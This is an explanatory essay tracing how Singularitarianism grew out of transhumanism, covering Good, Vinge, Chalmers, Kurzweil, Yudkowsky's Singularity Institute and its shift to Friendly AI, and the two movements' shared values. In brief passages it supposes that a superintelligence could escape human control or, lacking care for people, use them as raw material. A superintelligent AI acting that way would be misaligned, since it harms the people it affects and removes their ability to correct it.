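# Singularitarianism and transhumanism: what they share, where they differ, and whether some projects can wait until after the Singularity

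## What do transhumanists and Singularitarians believe?

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to use technology to fundamentally improve the human condition, including how long people live, how well they think and what their bodies can do. Singularitarianism is a younger and narrower movement that grew out of it around 2000. Singularitarians want an intelligence greater than any human's to be created, an event they call the Singularity. They put this ahead of other transhumanist goals because they expect those goals to be easier to achieve afterward. Most early Singularitarians also considered themselves transhumanists, but many transhumanists have doubted that any Singularity is coming.

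### Transhumanism and its projects

The usual definition of transhumanism comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998 and wrote its FAQ. In the FAQ, Bostrom (2003) gives the word two meanings. Transhumanism is a movement whose members believe that people can and should improve the human condition "through applied reason", especially by developing technologies that eliminate ageing and raise intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and by making those technologies widely available. It is also the study of the promise, dangers and ethics of such technologies.

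The definition sets no date and favours no single technology. It comes with a strong commitment to personal choice. Bostrom wants a world in which some people enhance themselves, others stay as they are, and everyone respects both decisions. Many transhumanists hope eventually to become "posthuman", by which Bostrom means a being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it no longer clearly counts as human. In his account, a posthuman could be an artificial intelligence from the start, a human mind running on a computer, or a biological person after many smaller improvements.

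Some of the movement's projects are much closer to practice than others. Life extension is medical work meant to slow, stop or reverse ageing. Bostrom argues that curing diseases one by one will not greatly lengthen healthy life unless medicine also slows ageing or replaces worn-out cells and tissues. Cryonics is the fallback for people who expect to die before life extension succeeds. Practitioners preserve the body at very low temperature after legal death, hoping that later medicine can revive it. Human enhancement includes drugs, genetic changes, implants and any other means of improving a person's abilities.

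Mind uploading is more speculative. Someone would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run that network on a computer, so that memory and personality continued as software. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, would build objects with atomic precision. Its central device, the assembler, would use microscopic computer-controlled arms to position reactive molecules precisely, and it could make copies of itself. Space settlement is the last item on the usual list.

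Some of these projects depend on others. Cryonics can work only if somebody learns to repair the damage that freezing does, and its supporters have mostly looked to nanotechnology for that. They have also looked to nanotechnology for cheap space travel. Other projects can proceed independently. Clinics already offered some forms of embryo screening when Bostrom wrote, without the help of a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas).

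### The Singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument behind the Singularity in 1965, before the idea had that name. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. He expected it to be built before the end of the twentieth century.

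He also attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage, while the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes it but doubts that anyone could meet it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge writes that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

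What Chalmers adds is a clear list of premises, so that a doubter can see which one to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one that stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then runs:

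1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or a deliberate effort to stop the work. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. If humans built the AI+, and it designs machines better than humans do, then it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

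Critics can dispute at least two assumptions in this argument. Chalmers assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, and he grants that some people will reject this. His third premise also assumes that the gains will continue. If the difficulty of each improvement grows faster than the machines' ability to make it, their intelligence will level off, perhaps not far above human level.

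Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", which concerns how fast machines think rather than how well. Suppose AI designers of human ability need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of computer processors, and each time they then move onto the faster processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 4, so the designers would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but Chalmers thinks the reasoning still gives some grounds for expecting speeds far beyond the human range.

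Vinge first called the event a "singularity" in a 1983 magazine article, and he set out his full argument ten years later in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that ran such trials much faster than we do would be ahead of us by a comparable margin. He borrowed the term because existing models of the future stop working beyond that point. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Rapid technical progress without it would be something else, an abundance of technology that society never properly absorbed.

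He described four ways of getting there:

1. Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

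The last two routes work through human beings, and even the second includes the people who use the network. Vinge grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was probably easier than pure AI, since it starts from a brain in which the hardest problems are already solved. Among other things, he suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to see what they could do together that neither could do alone. He had also hoped these routes would be safer, but by the end of the essay he could not say that they were. A reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

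In the third and fourth routes, human enhancement leads to a Singularity once it is advanced enough. A transhumanist who works on brain implants may therefore be working towards a Singularity even if she doesn't care about one, and anyone who plans to leave enhancement until afterwards assumes that one of the other routes will produce a Singularity first.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. If it never arrived, he wrote, engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would end up with very powerful machines that never "woke up".

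### Two meanings of "Singularitarian"

In the sense that matters most here, a Singularitarian is someone who thinks the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Believing Vinge's forecast is not enough. The word had meant a person who believes in a coming singularity, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it this activist sense in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He roughly rated commitment at 25 per cent for helping when a chance happens to arise, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for planning and creating them.

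Yudkowsky's definition has two further conditions. The Singularity must be a natural event that people bring about with technology, so anyone who awaits it as a religious apocalypse should use another word. It must also be for humanity at large. He gives the example of a woman who believes that the first person to upload will win everything and leave everyone else behind, and who intends to be that person. She is not a Singularitarian, even though she wants a Singularity, because she is unwilling to share the fate of the majority.

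The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word differently in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. This definition doesn't require action, or even approval. Kurzweil also defines the Singularity itself more broadly, as a future period, at about 2045, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Some people have since come to use "Singularitarian" even more loosely, for anyone who predicts a Singularity, according to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. The entry also says that Yudkowsky has suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who keep to the activist sense call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

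The activist must decide what to stop doing, a question that Kurzweil's reflective reader can avoid. The early Singularitarians answered it with the deferral claim, which holds that a given project is better left until after the Singularity, when a greater intelligence could carry it out faster or better. On this view, someone who wants to see people living on Mars should stop designing rockets and help create that intelligence, which can design better rockets later.

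In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early guide for readers who already knew transhumanist ideas, Worley writes that Singularitarians differ from other transhumanists partly because they work only on the technologies that lead to the Singularity. They let other advances wait for the rapid development afterwards or "become moot", since some projects might never need doing.

### Which Singularity the deferral claim needs

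Whether these beliefs are plausible depends on what is meant by the Singularity. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found, Yudkowsky sorted the current meanings into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict, and he found it very annoying when people conflated the three schools.

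Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Acceleration gives people some reason to put off a difficult task until the next decade, when tools will be better, but the same reason will apply again in every later decade, so acceleration alone never gives them a reason to start. Progress also depends on people working on projects, and it would stall if they all waited.

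Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that minds better than ours will produce a future different in kind from anything in the past. In the strong version, that future is wholly unpredictable. Yudkowsky notes that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level. The strong version defeats the deferral claim, since a person who can predict nothing about the world after the Singularity cannot predict that anyone there will be curing diseases or building rockets. Worley compares life after the Singularity to the inside of a black hole, which nobody can visit, but then says that he expects an end to pain and lives as long as people want. He does not address the conflict.

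The tension is real but may not be fatal. A weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win, but only by knowing that it was built to win. Predicting what a superintelligence would bring about with the same confidence would require knowing its goals.

The third school, that of Good and Yudkowsky himself, is the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds can improve the technology, creating a feedback loop. In the strong version, Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement triggers on average *k* further improvements of similar size. The process dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows until it meets a physical limit if *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky claims that *k* is above 1 and that the growth is very fast. Extending today's trend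 in computing power to 2099 contradicts this claim, because progress would speed up once smarter minds were doing the work. It also contradicts the strong version of the event horizon.

The deferral claim depends on the core of this third meaning, that something much more capable than human researchers will be able to take over their unfinished work. Neither a smooth curve nor an unknowable future implies this. The claim doesn't require the infinities of the speed explosion or an overnight transformation. It does require Good's condition, or some other reason to think the new intelligence will do the work people have left for it. It also requires at least a rough date. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, which is soon enough for his argument but doesn't help a sixty-year-old woman decide whether research on ageing can wait.

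## How did Singularitarianism grow out of transhumanism?

The Extropians, an organised group of transhumanists in the 1990s, first used the word "Singularitarian" for people who believed that a Singularity was coming. Yudkowsky turned Singularitarianism into a movement between April 1999 and July 2000.

### The Extropians and their vocabulary

Transhumanist ideas are much older than any transhumanist organisation. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom traces them to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. He quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, who asked in the eighteenth century whether it would be absurd to expect the human race to keep improving without limit. The Extropians date only from the late 1980s, when the philosopher Max More began gathering people around "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy.

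The Extropians' politics were largely libertarian. In a March cover story, The Observer (1995) listed Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek among their influences, along with Nietzsche, chaos theory, comic books, cryonics and nanotechnology. The reporter also found Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake and a "mini-dictionary" of new words. Some members had taken new names as a first step towards transforming themselves. Max More had been Max O'Connor, and another notable Extropian went by Mark Plus.

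In a glossary of December 2001, More credits Plus with "evoluture", a half-serious word from June 1991 for an organism produced by evolution, as opposed to a "creature". That same month, Yudkowsky (2001) posted definitions to the Extropians' mailing list and credited Plus with "Singularitarian", also from 1991. The word is two years older than Vinge's paper on the coming Singularity. Plus used it for anyone who believed the concept of a Singularity, so it would have included someone who expected one and dreaded it.

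### A separate mailing list

Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and came to transhumanism as a teenager. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls reading *A Step Farther Out* by Jerry Pournelle at age nine. Pournelle, a science-fiction author, wrote it in response to writers who predicted famine and wanted to regulate nuclear power. Yudkowsky first saw the word "Singularity" in a collection of Vinge's stories. At seventeen he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity".

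On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he was starting a list for Singularitarians. He called the Extropians list "the original parent" of the new one and repeated three complaints about the older list: members spent too little time on what to do now, the people talking had no resources to act, and too many posts were poor (Yudkowsky, 1999). The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", and they were to use it for specific projects, business proposals and requests for help.

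He vetted every applicant. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors, and he admitted that his standards would depend on supply and demand. Since Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, he expected to let in "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. He sent other topics back to the parent list, including most discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle.

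The last exclusion best shows how Yudkowsky's thinking changed. In 1999 he took it as settled that the Singularity was worth having, and he treated debate about it as a distraction from getting there. By 2001, his main work was figuring out how to make a superintelligence benevolent.

### The Principle of Activism

Yudkowsky later wrote that Plus had coined the word but "didn't do much with it", a remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on Singularitarianism. When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed.

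He set out the new meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he published on 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. In an earlier draft he had tried to write strict tests that would apply even to an AI, but they needed so many qualifications that most stopped being interesting. He kept four principles as parts of the definition and offered the others as descriptions of what most Singularitarians thought.

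One of the four is the Principle of Activism. Yudkowsky says the old definition of a Singularitarian was someone who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. He changes "-arian" to mean an active advocate rather than a believer, and "Singularity" to mean the event itself rather than the idea of it. A lecturer who persuades a thousand people that a singularity is coming counts as a Singularitarian only if he is trying to help bring it about.

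The test was less strict in practice. Yudkowsky accepted as Singularitarians people who wanted only a particular kind of Singularity and people who helped out of curiosity. He conceded that for many members activism might for now consist of "waiting for something to do", as long as they were willing to act.

He also says that the movement's intellectual heritage is transhumanism and Extropianism, both individualist and openly hostile to authority. Elsewhere he traces that heritage further back, from an anarcho-capitalist strain of transhumanism (one that wants private property and markets without a state) to libertarian science fiction, and from that to science and engineering.

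This is one participant's account, and it fits his own childhood reading suspiciously well. But the mailing lists support the link to the Extropians, and his behavior shows their influence. In September 2000 members were arguing over whether to call themselves "Singularitarians" or "Singularians", and one member jokingly proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) replied that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian and told the member to wash out his mouth with soap. The account covers only one branch of transhumanism, however. Yudkowsky does not mention the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and Pearce had already founded by then, among the movement's ancestors.

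### The Plan to Singularity

On the day he published the Principles, Yudkowsky also released *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The announcement to the Extropians gave a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon", but in the plan itself he preferred 2005.

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, through a war fought with self-replicating weapons. He chose 2005 and 2020 as the probable deadline for reaching the Singularity before that happened, not as forecasts. He wrote that Singularitarians could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. Success meant at least one "transhuman" mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and decide what to do next. Failure meant any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system.

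He chose AI as the means because he thought it was easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. The programmers would write a "seed AI" that was less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself until it passed human ability. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in game-playing and chip design.

Yudkowsky believed that a seed AI was too big a job for any one team with a realistic budget, so most of the plan was about getting other people to do the work. Singularitarians would first write a programming language, Flare, and a basic AI architecture, Aicore, and give away the source code as the makers of Linux had done. They would then offer the AI to businesses as a programming tool, starting with an intelligent debugger, because he thought source code was the natural domain of a computer-based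 mind and human programmers were like blind painters. Companies would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow up around it and pay for the improvements. Finally, a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would fund the final seed AI and run what he called the Last Program on rented supercomputers.

The institute was to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it found a major sponsor. Yudkowsky expected the money to come from Silicon Valley millionaires, because even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their income from a few large donors.

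He hoped to avoid publicity. He thought the safest path needed programmers who believed in seed AI, politicians who did not interfere, and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He had dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the Internet, partly because it would invite regulation, and he noted that the project might have to move to Australia or China. This secrecy fits poorly with his insistence that the Singularity is for humanity at large. He acknowledged the ethical problem of leaving out the "average guy", but called it "somewhat moot" because everyone would find out eventually.

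Yudkowsky declared large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, eight months after publishing it. He now believed he understood seed AI well enough to build it with fewer resources, so a private team could do it in three stages. He dropped the open-source project from the plan, and the AI industry seemed to him unnecessary. He kept the original strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

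### The Institute and SL4

Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki compilation of dates. Their stated mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The Institute obtained tax-exempt status the following April, which let American donors deduct their gifts. In a notice to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly.

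A second mailing list, SL4, had begun in February 2000. Its members discussed a wider range of topics than the Singularitarian list did, including transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rank how much future change a person can accept calmly. People at Level Four can consider the Singularity itself without alarm. The Foresight Institute suggested that people could quickly find their own level by noticing which levels seemed boring, since those would be below it, and which seemed flaky, since those would be above it.

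The scale ranked transhumanists by how extreme a future they could accept, with Singularitarians at the top. Yudkowsky meant it to measure what no longer shocked a person, so someone at Level Two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". People soon used it to measure what fascinated them instead, a change he noted in October 2000 and generally accepted. A doctor hoping to slow ageing and a programmer hoping to build a superintelligence may both be transhumanists, but the programmer would rank higher because a future with superintelligence is more extreme than one with slower ageing.

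### From speed to Friendly AI

The early Singularitarians' hurry rested on a belief about morality. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be "super-ethical", and that its ethics would look to us like kindness and love. If that is true, it hardly matters who builds the first superintelligence or how, because any sufficiently intelligent mind will work out what is right and do it. The remaining concern is the harm caused by delay. He wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that he wanted all four of his grandparents to live to see the Singularity.

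The reasoning fails if an intelligent mind can have any set of goals. A superintelligence that does not care about people may do nothing for them or may use them as raw material, so having it sooner would not benefit them. By 2001 Yudkowsky thought both outcomes were possible. In the revised Principles he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but he no longer claimed to know whether such ethics would include kindness to humans.

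Yudkowsky's answer was to design AI to be benevolent. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he separates AI researchers' goal of creating a mind of human ability or greater from the question of whether that mind will benefit the world. He had earlier treated the two as one question. The book-length document describes the features he thought a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. He released a draft on 18 April 2001 and the full version that June.

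By December, Yudkowsky had defined a Friendly AI in his glossary entries as "broadly speaking, one of the good guys". It works roughly within humanity's moral frame of reference, makes decisions that benefit people and do not harm them, and can become at least as wise about moral questions as a mind derived from a human. He did not want to program in one fixed morality, because he expected people to keep discovering that their present moral ideas were wrong.

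The change was gradual. The Institute's mission included the word "Friendly" from the start. Yet Yudkowsky still wrote in the Principles, which he revised one day after releasing the draft on Friendly AI, that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. For a time he favored both speed and safety, because he still feared that nanotechnology would come first. The two conflict only if careful work takes longer, and he had not yet concluded that it would take much longer.

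As a result, it became harder to argue that some projects could wait until after the Singularity. In 1999 a Singularitarian could tell a cancer researcher that a superintelligence would soon do her job better, and assume that it would want to. After 2001 the same promise depended on somebody solving the problem of Friendliness before the Singularity.

The Institute soon found that it lacked the people for this work. Its volunteers started work on the Flare programming language in July 2001 and gave it up in 2003. That April, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed bright programmers and an executive director, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. He later helped to start the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong for the same purpose. The Institute kept its links with other transhumanists and sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences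 in 2004 and 2005.

### How the Institute lost its name

Kurzweil brought the label to a far larger audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. In its chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", he set out his own vision of technology improving the world. He used the word without Yudkowsky's requirement that a Singularitarian work to bring about the Singularity.

The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later admitted in Scientific American that it "didn't go well", because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. This was an easy assumption to make because the two men had worked together. Kurzweil helped the Institute launch its annual Singularity Summit in 2006, and for some years the Institute listed him as a board member. Luke Muehlhauser, a later director, concluded from the minutes that there had been a misunderstanding and that for most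 of that time Kurzweil had not known he was on the board.

In 2008 Kurzweil and others founded Singularity University, which taught and promoted new technologies. The Bay Area then had two organisations with "Singularity" in their names and little else in common. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox (2013) writes that even by Kurzweil's definition the University's activities had little to do with the Singularity. Yudkowsky called them "technoyay". Muehlhauser objected that Kurzweil's Singularity is about accelerating change, and that a school that helps people contribute to that change is working on the Singularity. Fox conceded that "Singularity" could now mean accelerating change in general, and had already concluded that it was time to stop using the word.

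The University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed as part of the sale to change its name. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013) gave the official reason as avoiding "brand confusion" with the University and did not mention any change of belief. Staff and supporters were fond of the old name, but the Institute had good reason to give it up, because its work depended on one particular meaning of "Singularity" and most people understood the word differently.

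Fox added that the Institute was trying to make a good intelligence explosion more likely and a bad one less likely, and was not rushing to build machine intelligence. Its founder, Yudkowsky, had wanted in 1999 to build it as soon as possible. In the Principles he had opposed even slowing down nanotechnology, although he expected it to cause a war. By 2023 he was campaigning in public for a halt to the development of advanced AI.

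### Who uses the word now

The label was rare soon after the renaming. *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+*, an essay Slate published in August 2014, says that few people are willing to call themselves Singularitarian and recommends "transhumanism" as the most useful general word. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016), Lincoln Cannon rejects the label. People often assumed it applied to him because he was a transhumanist and spoke enthusiastically about Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He takes a Singularitarian to be someone who advocates the idea of the Technological Singularity, which is close to what Plus had meant by the word in 1991.

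Critics of the AI industry have since used the word as the "S" in "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of ideologies they regard as connected. The "T" and the first "E" stand for transhumanism and Extropianism. An Asterisk article on the acronym defines Singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence "in the medium-term future". This definition is also based on belief, and it would cover many AI researchers who have never heard of the Principles.

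The British futurist David Wood is one of the few people who still use the word for their own position, which he calls the "Singularitarian Stance". In the preface to *The Singularity Principles*, he defines the Singularity as the emergence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the transformation of human life that follows. He expects the change to be profound, and "profoundly bad" if people do not pay attention, so he wants them to learn how to make a good outcome more likely. Wood keeps the activism of 2000, but he focuses more on making the Singularity go well than on bringing it about.

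Leaders of AI companies write about the Singularity without calling themselves Singularitarians. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a six-word story on social media: "near the singularity; unclear which side." That June, in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He described AI that helps researchers build better AI as an early form of self-improvement, which is Good's idea. But he also expected the Singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each step seeming manageable to the people living through it, which is closer to Kurzweil's view.

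## Which commitments do the two movements share?

Transhumanists and Singularitarians agree on most of what they want. Both think human nature can change and regard death and involuntary suffering as evils to end. They rely on technology rather than mysticism, hope for endless growth open to everyone, and distrust authority, especially when it tries to ban a technology.

Four texts from around the turn of the century allow a close comparison. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) set out seven principles for More's own branch of transhumanism. The World Transhumanist Association issued its Transhumanist Declaration the same year and later revised it. Bostrom then wrote an essay on transhumanist values that derived the movement's aims from one core value, the opportunity to explore what posthuman life could be like. The fourth text is Yudkowsky's Principles of 2000.

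| Commitment | More | Transhumanist Declaration | Bostrom's values | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nature is not fixed | Humans are a transitional stage | Most human potential is unrealised | Human nature is unfinished | No species can keep human-level minds forever |
| Death and suffering are evils | Indefinite lifespan | Overcome ageing and involuntary suffering | Save lives, above all by slowing ageing | End death, pain and poverty |
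| The means are technological | Intelligent Technology | New technologies, with research into their risks | Technology, in addition to education and culture | Ultratechnology |
| Growth is endless and open to all | Perpetual Progress | Wide personal choice over one's own life | Everyone can become posthuman | Apotheosis |
| Authority and bans are suspect | Open Society, Self-Direction | Personal choice, with responsible policymaking | Personal choice, with limits where others are affected | Independence, Nonsuppression |

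The agreement comes partly from personal contact and shared reading. Max More thanked Bostrom for comments on his drafts and contributed to Bostrom's FAQ. More's reading list includes Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* and Vinge's *True Names*, both of which had influenced Yudkowsky.

Only one principle named in Yudkowsky's column, Ultratechnology, is among the four that define a Singularitarian. A person could reject Apotheosis, Independence and Nonsuppression and still be a Singularitarian.

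### Human nature and death

Max More places humans between their animal ancestors and a posthuman future. Bostrom agrees and gives a reason to pursue that future. A chimpanzee lacks the brain to understand human philosophy, and humans may lack the brain for other kinds of thought and experience. If so, the lives open to us now are a small sample of those that physics allows, and some of the others may be extremely good.

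A sceptic could reply that people have no reason to pursue goods they can't appreciate. Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are exactly the things you would want to desire if you knew them fully and were reasoning at your best. Nobody is acquainted with posthuman life yet, so it may contain things that people already value in Lewis's sense without knowing it. This argument shows only that such goods are possible. Posthuman life might also contain new kinds of misery, and Bostrom recommends exploring it in small, careful steps.

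Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, cites the figure of 150,000 deaths a day as a reason to hurry. He imagines someone painlessly killing everyone on Earth and instantly replacing them with six billion similar people. He thinks this would be a great wrong, because human beings are not disposable. For the same reason, he is not satisfied with a future full of posthumans if everyone now alive has died before it arrives.

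The two men draw different practical conclusions. Bostrom makes anti-ageing medicine a key priority, because curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy. He also wants cryonics available for those who die too soon. In 2000, Yudkowsky was working on the Singularity, which he hoped would end old age along with poverty, torture and every other evil he could name.

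Yudkowsky later argued in a 2007 essay that transhumanism is a simpler form of humanism. He begins with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway track and a 45-year-old man with a debilitating illness. Anyone would save the girl and cure the man, he says, and the obvious rule behind both judgments is that life and health are good, while death and sickness are bad. By the same rule, it is good to drag a 95-year-old off the track, and to restore a 120-year-old to full health if medicine ever can. Anyone who disagrees has to name the age at which more healthy life becomes bad and explain why. Yudkowsky also thinks it makes no difference whether the rescuer uses a stretcher, penicillin or some future nanotechnology.

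Yudkowsky then applies the argument to intelligence. If a brain disease threatened to lower a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, it would be good to prevent the loss. His sister has an IQ of 110, so it should also be good to raise hers to 120, if that can be done without side effects. Yudkowsky sees no point at which more life or more intelligence becomes bad, so he sets no upper limit on either. He calls this rule simpler than conventional bioethics because it has no exceptions.

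The argument works well against people who think a very long life is bad in itself. It works less well against someone who thinks an extra year matters less at 150 than at six, or that it is good for the person who gets it but places too great a burden on everyone else. Someone can hold either view without believing that life turns bad at a certain age. The IQ example has a similar weakness, because losing an ability you have built your life around may be worse than gaining it would be good. A donor who accepts the whole argument still has to decide whether to fund research on ageing or on AI.

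### Technology rather than mysticism

Max More prefers science to mysticism and technology to prayer. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, from Humanity+ (called the World Transhumanist Association until 2009), groups transhumanism with secular humanism and Confucianism as worldviews that guide people's lives without supernatural belief.

Yudkowsky's Principle of Ultratechnology made a commitment to technology a condition of being a Singularitarian. He jokingly defined technology as doing something by pressing a button, magic as doing it by chanting a spell, and ultratechnology as doing "something really cool" by pressing a button. Under this principle, a new philosophy of life cannot count as greater-than-human intelligence, however wise it makes people. The hardware has to improve, through AI, changes to the brain or a link between brains and computers. More's view is broader, since his methods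 of self-improvement include meditation and critical thinking as well as drugs and computers.

Yudkowsky did not exclude religious people, even those who wanted the Singularity for religious reasons, as long as their beliefs did not affect the engineering. He said he would use a magical ritual to create an AI if he were convinced it would work, but history gave him no reason to expect that.

Most transhumanists were secular too. In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (2007), James Hughes, a sociologist and former secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, reports surveys of its members from 2004 and 2005. Sixty-two per cent of respondents were secular or atheist, and 24 per cent were religious or spiritual. But 93 per cent expected human progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, so some of the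 religious or spiritual respondents must have agreed.

More also warned against secular kinds of faith. He defined faith in a better future as confidence that an outside force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. A superintelligence could easily be another such force. Singularitarians who are trying to build one are at least taking the initiative, as More wanted and as Yudkowsky's Principle of Activism requires. People who put off their own projects and wait for somebody else's superintelligence are harder to defend on More's terms.

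### Endless growth for everyone

Yudkowsky called the best possible outcome Apotheosis, which means raising a human being to the rank of a god. He meant that every person would keep growing in mind, intelligence and strength of personality forever, not that they would live without pain or enjoy endless physical pleasure. This is close to More's Perpetual Progress. More refused to design a perfect society and preferred what he called an "extropia", an open framework in which people try out different institutions and keep improving them. Yudkowsky accepted the word "Utopia", but his would also never stop changing.

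Neither movement required its members to believe that this would happen. Yudkowsky accepted that Apotheosis was unattainable in many possible futures. Bostrom denies that transhumanism entails optimism about technology, and the Declaration includes a warning that misusing technology could lead to the loss of most or all of what we value.

However, More and Bostrom meant different things by "everyone". More holds that nobody may stop you from improving yourself, and that helping other people do the same is a virtue, but you have no duty to sacrifice your own interests for it. Bostrom goes further and wants everybody to have a real opportunity to become posthuman, partly out of fairness and partly because wide access would win public support and improve each person's own chances.

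Yudkowsky argued under the Principle of Globalism that the technology would involve forces so large that the differences between individual people would hardly matter, and whatever happened would happen to everyone. That would make a policy on access unnecessary. If he was wrong, somebody will have to decide who gets what, and Bostrom's reasons for sharing will matter a great deal.

### Authority and bans on technology

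Distrust of government was common among early transhumanists. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) wrote that the movement had grown out of a white, male and affluent American Internet culture and had generally held a militant version of that culture's libertarianism, though it was becoming more diverse. Some of this libertarianism survived among Yudkowsky's later readers. According to a comment under LessWrong's early *survey results*, 45 per cent of respondents were libertarians.

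Max More softened his position during the 1990s. His 1995 principles included "Spontaneous Order", which he thought the free market embodied. By 1998 he had replaced it with "Open Society", which allows many kinds of institution, including hierarchical ones, as long as people are free to leave. He still rejected coercion, even when its supporters claimed it was for the good of all.

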